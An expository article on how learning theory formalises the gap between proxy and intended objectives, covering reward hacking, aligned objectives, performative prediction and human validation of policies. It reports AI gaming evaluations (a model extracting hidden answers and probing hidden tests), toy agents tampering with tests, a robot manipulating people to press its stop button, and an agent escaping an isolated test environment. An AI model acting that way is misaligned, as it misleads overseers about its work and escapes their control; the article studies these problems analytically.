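# Formal definitions of AI alignment in learning theory: how the gap between stated and intended goals is modelled, and what can be proved

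## Objectives, proxies and what a learning guarantee says

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers or users want. The designer of a learning system supplies an objective that a computer can evaluate, and a training procedure searches for behaviour that does well on it. This objective usually differs from what the designer wants, which is harder to write down. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when such a search succeeds and how much data it needs, offers several exact definitions of when the computable objective is good enough.

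The *intended objective* is what the designer or user really wants. The *proxy* is the computable objective used in its place for training or scoring. The *specification gap* is the difference between them.

A measurement from June 2026 shows how large the gap can be. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software harness. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that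 contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure and gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40). If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400). METR considers none of these figures robust.

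The proxy here is the automatic check on each task, and the intended objective is a solution within the rules. All three treatments use the same runs of the model, yet the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. The case concerns only scoring, so it does not show which training objective, if any, produced the habit of cheating. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

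### Learning from data

In supervised learning the system receives examples, each a pair of an input $x$ (a picture, say) and a target $y$ (whether it contains a cow). A *distribution* $\mathcal D$ describes how often each pair turns up. A *hypothesis* $h$ is a rule that turns inputs into answers, and the *hypothesis class* $\mathcal H$ is the set of rules that the training procedure can choose from, for instance all settings of the weights of a neural network. A *loss* $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The learner then looks for, in the notation of Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*,

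$$\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H} L(h),\qquad L(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell(x,y,h(x))\big].$$

The learner never sees $\mathcal D$ itself, only a finite sample from it. A *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct") bounds the damage. If $\hat h$ is the rule that the learner returns after $m$ independent examples, then

$$\Pr\Big[L(\hat h)\le \min_{h\in\mathcal H}L(h)+\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

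Here $\varepsilon$ is the error the user will tolerate and $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a sample for which the guarantee fails. For a finite class and losses between 0 and 1, a standard calculation shows that $m\ge 2\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough if the learner picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the sample. With 1,000 candidate rules, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 2,120 examples.

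Both sides of the inequality use the same loss and the same distribution. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that the guarantee covers the step from seen to unseen examples, but does not by itself ensure that a low expected loss achieves what the designer intended.

### Learning by acting

A cow detector's answers have no effect on the next picture. In reinforcement learning the system's choices help to determine what it meets next. The environment is in some *state* $s$, the system takes an *action* $a$, the environment moves to a new state, and a *reward function* $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. A *policy* $\pi$ gives a probability for each action after each observation. Its *return* is the expected total reward, with a discount factor $\gamma<1$ that makes later steps count for less:

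$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}F^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The second form comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). The *visit counts* $F^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. For any reward function, a policy's return depends only on its visit counts and is linear in them, so a policy whose counts lie halfway between those of two others earns the average of their returns. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) multiplies the counts and returns by $1-\gamma$, so that the counts add up to one and form a probability distribution, called the "occupancy measure". This rescaling doesn't change which of two policies is better.

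Write $R^*$ for the intended reward and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. The *regret* of a policy is its shortfall on the intended reward:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{R^*}(\pi')-J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

In a toy example, a program-repair agent has one state and three actions: repair the code, tamper with the tests, or wait. With $\gamma=0.9$, the visit counts add up to 10. The intended reward is 1 for repairing and 0 for the other actions. The proxy reward, which counts passed tests, is 1 for repairing, 2 for tampering and 0 for waiting. An agent that splits its steps evenly between repairing and tampering has visit counts of 5 and 5, a proxy return of 15 and an intended return of 5. The best attainable intended return is 10, so the agent's regret is 5. The policy with the highest proxy return tampers at every step. Its proxy return is 20, its intended return is 0, and its regret is 10, the highest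 possible.

### Too little data, imperfect optimisation, the wrong objective

Learning theory has a well-developed account of why a trained system falls short. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the expected excess loss by a sum of terms for three kinds of error. Approximation error arises when the hypothesis class is too narrow to contain the best predictor. Statistical error arises because a finite sample does not exactly match the distribution. Optimisation error arises when training stops short of the best fit to the sample. Many alignment results remove approximation error by assuming *realizability*, meaning that the class being searched contains the true reward, or a policy that meets every requirement.

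The other two can be traded against each other. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) credits Bottou and Bousquet with the observation that, when computing power is the bottleneck, a rough fit to all the data can beat a precise fit to part of it. All these terms, though, refer to a single loss and a single distribution. An error in the choice of objective has no term of its own. It can be added by hand. Let $L$ be the expected loss under the proxy and $L_{\text{int}}$ the expected loss under the intended objective. Then

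$$L_{\text{int}}(\hat h)-\min_h L_{\text{int}}(h)=\big[L_{\text{int}}(\hat h)-L(\hat h)\big]+\big[L(\hat h)-\min_h L(h)\big]+\big[\min_h L(h)-\min_h L_{\text{int}}(h)\big].$$

Data and better optimisation shrink the middle bracket. The outer two come from the specification gap.

Suppose that half of the cow detector's training pictures contain a cow, always on grass, and the other half show roads, beaches and rooms with neither cows nor grass. The class contains two rules. The shape rule detects the animal itself and errs on 1% of pictures, both in training and in use, because some cows are half hidden. The grass rule labels a picture "cow" whenever it contains grass, and it never errs on the training distribution. In use, 10% of pictures show a cow on sand and another 10% show an empty meadow, so the grass rule is wrong 20% of the time. A learner that returns the grass rule has a middle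 bracket of zero. Its excess loss on the intended task is $0.20+0-0.01=0.19$, all of it from the specification gap.

More pictures of the same kind make the learner more likely to choose the grass rule, even though the PAC guarantee holds throughout. In a sample of 50, the shape rule has a 61% chance of making no mistakes, in which case the two rules tie. In a sample of 1,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, so the learner chooses the grass rule almost every time.

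Real image classifiers have made this mistake. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists the cow on the beach as a known failure, along with a hillside with no animals that a network labelled as a herd of grazing sheep. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the effect using wildlife cameras, whose backgrounds hardly change. Their network misclassified 19% of animal pictures from the locations where it had trained and 41% from new locations in the same region, although the overall mix of species was similar. They then trained on pictures cropped to the animal, using a quarter, half and all of the images from each training location. Accuracy at new locations rose from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4%, and they concluded that more images per location would not solve the problem. Their fitted curves suggest that more examples of a species help somewhat,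 though the curves fit loosely. Even on those curves, it took about 10,000 examples, twenty times as many, to bring the error at new locations down to what 500 achieved at familiar ones.

Pictures of cows on beaches would help. They change the distribution, though, and the distribution is half of the objective, so adding them amounts to choosing a better proxy. The loss is the other half. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention the hinge loss, a smooth-to-optimise substitute that engineers minimise when they really care about the number of wrong answers. They also name a case where the gap can close: if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides, then passing the check is the desired outcome. (Training can also fail to produce the goal that the designer did specify, which is a separate problem.)

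### Three choices in every definition

A definition of alignment has to measure the outer brackets, or at least specify when they are harmless. This requires choosing something to represent the intended goal, a relation the proxy must have to it, and a range of policies or situations over which that relation must hold.

| Definition | What stands for the intention | Required relation | Where it must hold |
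|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | a verifier that accepts or rejects a whole course of events | policies that nearly maximise the proxy lead to acceptable events with high probability | all near-best policies for the proxy |
| Skalse and colleagues | a reward function | the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite order | any stated set of policies |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | a reward function | positive correlation between the two rewards | states and actions that a reference policy visits |
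| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | a distribution over requirements | success on the training requirements carries over to the rest | requirements drawn from that distribution |

A *reference policy* is a trusted or existing way of behaving. A *requirement* consists of a loss, a data distribution and a threshold of acceptable loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this triple a "proxy", which would clash with the use of that word above.

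The formal stand-in for the intended goal limits what a theorem can express. A verifier that only separates catastrophes from other outcomes cannot distinguish a good outcome from a mediocre one. A reward function grades outcomes, but it assumes that the intention fits into one number per state and action. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Abel and colleagues that such rewards cannot express every ordering of policies. A list of requirements is easier to write but can be incomplete. Some models instead put a person in the environment, and the system has to infer that person's goal while it acts.

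Some definitions compare two objectives, while others judge a single policy. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the intended return. They contrast this with the definition in Brown and colleagues (2020), who call a policy $\varepsilon$-value aligned if its value in every state is close to the best possible under the true reward. Neither property implies the other. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) uses a third criterion, learnability. It assumes that the true reward is an unknown member of a known class, which is learnable exactly when a certain measure of the class's complexity is finite.

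The same proxy can be judged differently depending on the range over which it is compared with the intended reward. The repair agent's proxy, the test count, is hackable over all policies, because switching from constant repair to constant tampering raises the proxy return from 10 to 20 and lowers the intended return from 10 to 0. Over policies that only repair or wait, the two rewards agree exactly. If a reference policy repairs on 70% of steps, waits on 29% and tampers on 1%, the correlation between the two rewards on those steps is 0.91. That makes the test count a reasonable proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though fully optimising it would reduce the intended return from 7 to 0.

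The general results have the same sensitivity. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems of Skalse and colleagues, one of them in corrected form. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy and every sufficiently small change to it), then any unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the intended reward does, leaving aside rewards that give every policy the same return. For a finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is always an unhackable proxy with a different ranking.

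### One symbol with two meanings

The symbol $\delta$ has different meanings in two of the papers discussed here. In the 2020 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of catastrophe, so with $\delta=0.05$ a policy passes even if it has a 5% chance of an unacceptable outcome. That paper uses $\nu$ for the chance that a check of the policy gives false assurance. In the 2026 paper, which shares two of its authors, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee itself fails, as in the PAC inequality above. A larger sample can make the chance of a failed guarantee as small as one likes, but the probability of catastrophe changes only if the policy does. The meaning of $\delta$ is therefore given each time it appears below.

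## Alignment as a property of the reward function, and the line between strategic and agnostic harm

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2020) define alignment as a property of a reward function. They then argue that this definition is too broad to be useful, replace it with a narrower one about how a system learns, and prove two theorems about the narrower definition.

### The verifier and the near-best policies

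The intended objective enters through an *alignment verifier*. This is a function $R_a$ that takes a whole sequence of states $\bar s=(s_1,\dots,s_T)$ and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable to humans and 0 if it is catastrophic. A policy $\pi$ and the workings of the environment together fix a probability distribution $P_\pi$ over such sequences. The distribution is *$\delta$-aligned* if

$$P_\pi\big[R_a(\bar s)=1\big]\ge 1-\delta ,$$

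so $\delta$ is here the tolerated probability of catastrophe.

The reward $R$ may depend on the whole course of events, and $J_R(\pi)$ is its expected value. A policy is an *$\varepsilon$-maximiser* if its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable. The reward function is an *$(\varepsilon,\delta)$-aligned objective* if every such policy is $\delta$-aligned:

$$J_R(\pi)\ge \max_{\pi'}J_R(\pi')-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_\pi\big[R_a(\bar s)=0\big]\le\delta .$$

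Training produces some near-best policy, and the designer cannot choose which, so a single near-best policy that is too dangerous disqualifies the reward function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues interpret the earlier literature as setting $\varepsilon=\delta=0$, so that no exact optimum may ever lead to catastrophe. This standard forbids even a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, but it applies only to exact optima, which real training almost never reaches.

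The paper's example comes from the film *Fantasia*. A robot has to fill a cauldron and receives a reward of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. It may flood the workplace, because more water makes it more likely that the cauldron counts as full. In his slides for a talk on the paper, *On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly*, Shalev-Shwartz attributes the gap between the stated and intended goals to the last drop of water, because people do not care whether the cauldron is 99.9% or 100% full.

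Suppose the robot has two policies. Careful filling has a return of 0.95 and a 0.001 chance of catastrophe. Flooding has a return of 0.99 and is certain to cause catastrophe. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the reward fails because flooding has the highest return. It would fail even if the two returns were swapped, because flooding would still be within 0.05 of the highest return.

The paper repairs almost any reward function by replacing $R$ with $R+c\,(R_a-1)$, where $c$ is a large number. Acceptable sequences keep their reward and catastrophic ones lose $c$. Careful filling now earns $0.95-0.001c$ and flooding earns $0.99-c$.

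| Penalty $c$ | Careful filling | Flooding | Is flooding within 0.05 of the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.990 | yes, it is the best |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.940 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.950 | 0.890 | no |

Careful filling has a higher return than flooding once $c$ exceeds about 0.04. Flooding remains near-best until $c$ exceeds about 0.09, because the penalty must exceed the original difference in return plus the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

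Even that is enough only if the robot has no other policies. Policies can be random, and at $c=0.1$ a robot that floods on 83% of runs and fills carefully on the rest is still within 0.05 of the best. To keep every such mixture below $\delta=0.01$, $c$ has to reach about 5.6. There is a general bound. Let some policy have return $J_0$ and catastrophe probability $p_0$, and let $J_{\max}$ be the highest return without the penalty. A near-best policy $\pi$ under the penalised reward has to satisfy $J_R(\pi)-c\,p(\pi)\ge J_0-c\,p_0-\varepsilon$, where $p(\pi)$ is its own catastrophe probability. Rearranging gives

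$$p(\pi)\le p_0+\frac{J_{\max}-J_0+\varepsilon}{c}.$$

For the cauldron with $c=10$, the bound is $0.001+0.09/10=0.01$. The bound stays above $p_0$ however large the penalty is, because the penalty only affects which of the available policies is chosen and cannot create a safe policy if none exists.

### Nobody can write the verifier down

The repair assumes that a computer can evaluate $R_a$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that people often have only an intuitive notion of it, which is hard to turn into an efficient program. Designers have to approximate $R_a$ by adding terms to the reward one at a time.

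The paper shows how this goes wrong with self-driving cars whose reward has three terms: a loss of 1 for an accident, a penalty for driving below the legal speed, and a penalty for jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). Some time after deployment, all the cars stop and the confused passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed, with nobody inside to disrupt the driving. None of the terms can be positive, so the highest possible score is zero, and an empty car on a clear road comes very close to it. The designer can add a term for carrying passengers, but the paper predicts that a strong enough optimiser will find another gap.

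Shalev-Shwartz's slides explain why a stop button doesn't solve the problem either. The robot loses reward when someone presses the button, so it may prevent people from pressing it. If the designer adds a large reward for the button being pressed, the robot will press it itself. If the designer forbids that, the robot will manipulate a person into pressing it.

A forum post, *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), disputes the premise. It holds that in 2026 people can convey to a computer what they mean and prefer, which nobody could do ten years earlier. If so, a language model that reads a description of events could serve as the verifier. How well this works depends less on how often the model errs than on whether a policy can exploit its errors. If the model misses 1% of floods at random, the expected penalty for flooding falls from $c$ to $0.99c$, and a slightly larger $c$ makes up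 for it. But if it misses every flood in which the water drains into the basement, a policy that floods the basement has a return of 0.99 and no penalty, so it beats careful filling at every value of $c$. A learned verifier is still a proxy, though a better one than a hand-written list of terms, perhaps much better.

### A definition that no technology passes

Suppose a designer's reward function covers safety, usefulness and comfort. Millions of robotic cars drive well, but they put professional drivers out of work, and social unrest follows. The verifier returns 0 for any sequence that ends in unrest. If such sequences have a probability above $\delta$, the reward function is misaligned, even though the cars did what their makers wanted.

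Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as a defect in their own definition. Demand for meat has increased the number of cows and so the amount of methane in the air, and billions of combustion engines have contributed to climate change. A definition that counts this kind of harm as an alignment failure rules out nearly every technology, and they consider a theory without boundaries empty.

Choosing a different verifier would fix this example but not the general problem. $R_a$ can be any function of the states, so a designer could choose one that evaluates a single car journey and excludes the labour market. But whether the cars caused the unrest depends on what would have happened without them, and a record of the actual states does not contain that information.

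Their own solution is to separate two ways in which harm can arise. In *strategic* misalignment, the learner changes how the world behaves while it is optimising its reward. In *agnostic* misalignment, the world stays as it was during optimisation, and the harm comes later, once people use the resulting policy. They class Netflix's recommendation system as agnostic: it learned viewers' preferences from existing data, and binge viewing emerged after the launch. (They leave open whether binge viewing is bad.)

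A *buffered environment* makes the distinction between strategic and agnostic harm exact. It has the same observations and actions as the real environment but its own set of states $\hat S$, and a mapping $\mu$ turns each real state into a buffered one. A driving simulator is the standard example, and a fixed dataset is another. Every policy produces two distributions over sequences, $P_\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat P_\pi$ in the buffered environment. A learner is *$\delta$-non-strategic* if it learns in a buffered environment and the policy it outputs is $\delta$-aligned there.

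The paper describes strategic harm as intentional, but its formal definition depends only on where the learning took place and how the final policy behaves there. A learner that trains in the real world cannot qualify, however harmless its policy, while one that trains in a simulator without ice can qualify even if its policy crashes in the first winter. If ice covers the road on 2% of trips and the policy crashes on half of those, the real chance of a crash is 1% and the simulated chance is zero. The paper classes all harm of this sort as either a butterfly effect or malicious use, which puts the icy crash in the same category as social unrest. That seems wrong for a crash that is immediate, easy to foresee and caused by an omission in the simulator.

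The definition also does not require the simulator to resemble the world. Two more quantities would connect them. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world, viewed through $\mu$, assign to any set of sequences. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a real catastrophe that looks acceptable once $\mu$ has simplified it. Then

$$P_\pi[\text{real catastrophe}]\le \delta+\eta+\rho .$$

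In the winter example, the simulated chance of a crash is zero and the whole 1% comes from the other two terms. The 2020 theorems concern only $\delta$.

Any technology can be misused, so the definition excludes malicious use for the same reason it excludes social unrest. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws a similar line between misuse and misalignment but addresses both. It proposes blocking malicious actors' access to dangerous capabilities to prevent misuse, and it proposes addressing misalignment by understanding why a system acts as it does and hardening the environments in which it acts. The two problems may not be fully separate, though. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably follows instructions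 will also follow a criminal's. They add that this trade-off is not inevitable in principle.

### Learning from data

The first theorem is that learning from data is non-strategic. "Learning from data" covers supervised learning and related methods, including training a language model to fill in missing words. The proof turns the dataset into a buffered environment.

1. The environment picks one of $m$ examples at random. Its state is the pair $(x,y)$, of which the learner observes only $x$.
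2. The learner's action is its answer $h(x)$, and the reward is $-\ell(x,y,h(x))$. Maximising the expected reward is then the same as minimising the average loss.
3. The answer has no influence on which pair comes up, so the distribution over states is the same for every hypothesis $h$.
4. The verifier's input consists of states alone. The probability that it returns 1 is therefore also the same for every $h$. If the distribution is $\delta$-aligned under one hypothesis, it is $\delta$-aligned under all of them.

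The fourth step requires the state to exclude the learner's answers, because otherwise the distribution over states would depend on $h$ and the proof would fail. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduce the verifier, they remark that defining it on states alone loses no generality. That is true in reinforcement learning generally, because the state can always include the latest action, but this proof does not allow that.

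The test therefore cannot detect harm that lies in a system's answers. For example, a model might read a patient's record and recommend a dose, where the states are pairs of records and correct doses. Recommending a lethal dose for every patient does not change those pairs, so a model that does this passes the test, as a perfect model would.

The theorem also requires the distribution to be acceptable, a condition that appears at the end of the proof but not in the statement. If 30% of the records in a road-safety dataset describe fatal crashes and the verifier rejects those records, the distribution is unacceptable for every $\delta$ below 0.3, whichever hypothesis is chosen and even if the resulting model would save lives.

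A narrower claim still holds: a learner that trains on fixed data cannot lower its loss by changing the data. This rules out one route to harm, but the paper calls such learners "safe", which implies much more.

The claim also covers only part of a system's development and use. During pre-training, a language model predicts words that people have already written, so its guesses do not affect the next passage. When the trained model writes, each word becomes part of its next input, and people read the result. In their 2020 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned against a further step, in which developers train a decent product on data, release it to the public, and then improve it through reinforcement learning on its interactions with real users. Their second example is a chatbot rewarded for making people happy, which learns that less intelligent people tend to be happier and steers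 its conversations accordingly. They thought the technology of 2020 was enough for such a scenario.

### When predictions change the data

The third step of the proof fails for a model that developers retrain after release, if people have acted on its predictions in the meantime. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. In their framework the data distribution depends on the model in use. A model with parameters $\theta$ produces the distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$, and its *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that it helps to create:

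$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

"Best" can then mean two things. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the distribution it produces, with that distribution held fixed, so retraining returns the same model.

Their biased-coin example separates the two, and it carries over to loans. The bank has a high-risk and a low-risk group. It predicts default rates of $\tfrac12+\theta$ and $\tfrac12-\theta$. The actual rates are $\tfrac12+b+k\theta$ and $\tfrac12-b-k\theta$, where $b$ is the real difference between the groups and $k$ is the strength of the feedback. Under squared loss, the stable model has $\theta=b/(1-k)$ and the optimal one has $\theta=b/(1-2k)$. With $b=k=0.2$:

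| Model | Predicted default rate, high-risk group | Actual rate with the model in use | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any feedback ($\theta=0.2$) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable ($\theta=0.25$) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal ($\theta=0.333$) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and on towards 0.25. The stable model's predictions come true. The optimal model's predictions are more extreme than the outcomes, but it still has a lower loss because they push both groups further from 50%, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

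This example measures the difference between agnostic and strategic harm. The stable model, reached by retraining, does not account for its own influence, while the optimal model benefits from it. Most of the harm to borrowers occurs without any strategy. With no feedback, 70% of the high-risk group would default. The stable model raises this to 75%, and the optimal model adds less than two more percentage points.

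Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. They call the distribution $k$-sensitive (writing $\varepsilon$ for $k$) if changing the parameters by some amount moves the distribution by at most $k$ times that amount. If $\beta$ bounds how fast the gradient of the loss can change and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, then retraining converges to a single stable model whenever $k<\gamma/\beta$. Above that threshold, it may not converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Drivers who all avoid the road forecast to be congested produce a similar pattern.

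They also show that every stable model lies within $2L_zk/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L_z$ measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data. This bound is loose when the feedback is strong or the loss is nearly flat. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for minimising the performative risk directly. These methods are progress for the bank, but by the standard of the 2020 paper they give the learner a reason to change the world it makes predictions about.

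Accurate predictions do not guarantee good outcomes either. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it brings about, in a very demanding sense, and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose that the default rate among borrowers always equals the predicted rate. Every prediction is then perfectly calibrated, but a prediction of 50% gives the largest expected squared loss, 0.25. Predictions of 0% and 100% both give a loss of zero, even though no borrower defaults in the first case and every borrower defaults in the second.

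Whether a learner exploits its influence over its inputs can depend on parts of the training procedure that are not usually considered part of the objective. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a content recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would still not learn it, even with unlimited capacity and experience.

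In a very small test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero at the next step. With variances of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step, while always predicting zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because each update depends only on the current error, so a benefit that arrives one step later has no effect on it.

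The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop. In *population-based training*, many learners run side by side, and the procedure periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 has an easier next step, so it scores well and gets copied. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though the loss function hadn't changed. In a second test, a reinforcement learner had to maximise only its immediate reward. Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action) failed this test in three of five runs, even without an outer loop.

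In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner and also made users' interests drift faster and further. Because the simulation has such drift built in, this shows that a change of training method can increase the drift, but not that real recommenders behave this way. The extra drift appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity. Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. It worked in most settings of the small tests but failed in the recommender.

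The first theorem therefore requires the buffer to surround the whole procedure. A company may train each version of its recommender on a fixed dataset, which makes each training run non-strategic. But if it tests the versions on live users, keeps the one with the most viewing time and collects the next dataset from those users, the combined process learns in the real world.

### Checking a policy in a simulator

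Reinforcement learning in a simulator has no general guarantee, because the policy's actions change the simulated states, so a person has to check the policy. The second theorem gives the number of checks needed under the paper's *human validator assumption*, which is that a person who observes a sequence in the buffered environment can determine whether it is aligned. If a person examines at least $\ln(1/\nu)/\delta$ independent runs of a policy and accepts them all, then with confidence $1-\nu$ the policy is $\delta$-aligned in the buffer. Here $\delta$ is again the tolerated probability of catastrophe, and $\nu$ is the chance that the check gives false assurance.

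The proof is short. Let $\delta'$ be the policy's true probability of catastrophe in the simulator. The chance that $m$ independent runs are all acceptable is $(1-\delta')^m$. Since $1-x\le e^{-x}$ for every $x$, this is at most $e^{-\delta' m}$. If the policy is worse than allowed, so that $\delta'>\delta$, then

$$(1-\delta')^m\le e^{-\delta' m}< e^{-\delta m}\le \nu$$

as soon as $m\ge\ln(1/\nu)/\delta$. The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, as $e^x\le 1-x$, which is false for every positive $x$. The slip does no damage, because the rest of the argument uses the correct version.

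For $\delta=0.001$ and $\nu=0.05$, the requirement is 2,996 runs, or about 250 hours of human review at five minutes per run. This number does not depend on how complicated the policy is, which makes the theorem attractive for large neural networks. But it grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, so a one-in-a-million risk would require about 250,000 hours. A risk of 0.001 per run is not small for a system in constant use, because the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches about 50% after 693 independent runs.

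The check can also reject policies that meet the standard. The careful cauldron-filler has a catastrophe probability of exactly 0.001, so it meets the standard for $\delta=0.001$, but it completes 2,996 runs without a catastrophe only 5% of the time. With $\delta=0.01$, the check requires only 300 runs, and the cauldron-filler passes 74% of the time.

Passing does not make a policy 95% likely to be safe. Suppose one candidate policy in a hundred never causes a catastrophe and the other 99 cause one on slightly more than 0.1% of runs. The safe policy always passes, and each of the others passes almost 5% of the time, so about five out of six policies that pass are bad. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the same warning about a similar test in their 2026 framework. The theorem also assumes the policy is fixed before the check. A team that trains and checks one bad policy after another can have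 a better than even chance of a false pass within 14 attempts.

All this checking has to happen inside the buffer because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, generating the runs in the real world could itself be dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe were 0.001 per run, 2,996 runs would produce about three catastrophes on average. The formal definition assumes that a policy's actions in the buffer affect only buffered states, but isolation can fail in practice. According to Geo.tv's *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), a test environment that OpenAI had described as "highly isolated" failed to contain an AI agent in July 2026.

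Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the human validator assumption is their weakest premise. In the chatbot example, the simulator might not represent intelligence explicitly, in which case a person reading the simulated conversations would see only cheerful users. They compare this to the theory that lead in pipes and dishes gradually dulled the minds of Rome's rulers, a connection that took centuries to make. They call this difficulty the "matrix problem", after the film, and leave it to future work. They expect the assumption to hold, if at all, only in narrowly defined applications.

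How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake the reviewer makes. If she notices each catastrophe with probability $q$, independently of the others, then a policy passes $m$ checks with probability $(1-q\delta')^m$, and the required number of runs becomes $\ln(1/\nu)/(q\delta)$. A reviewer who catches half of all catastrophes needs 5,992 runs instead of 2,996. But if the harm occurs in a part of the run that she doesn't see, then $q=0$ and a catastrophic policy passes every check, however many runs she reviews.

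## Proxies that can never mislead: agreement between two rankings of policies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy return can never lower the intended return. With such a proxy, nobody would need to check policies one at a time. Their formal definition is symmetric in the two rewards.

Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

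$$J_{R_1}(\pi)<J_{R_1}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{R_2}(\pi)>J_{R_2}(\pi').$$

Two rewards are *unhackable* on a set of policies if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Ties are allowed, so one reward may give two policies the same return while the other separates them. A reward is *trivial* on the set if it gives every policy the same return. Such a reward never conflicts with another, but training cannot use it to choose between policies. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order, ties included. It follows that a pair is unhackable if either reward is trivial or the two are equivalent. The interesting question is whether any other pairs are.

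Unhackability is not transitive. A trivial reward is unhackable with respect to every other reward, including two that contradict each other. A designer therefore can't guarantee a safe proxy by replacing the reward in steps, even if each new reward is safe with respect to the one before.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the return is the total value of the rooms it cleans.

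| Intended values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: the attic alone outscores bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
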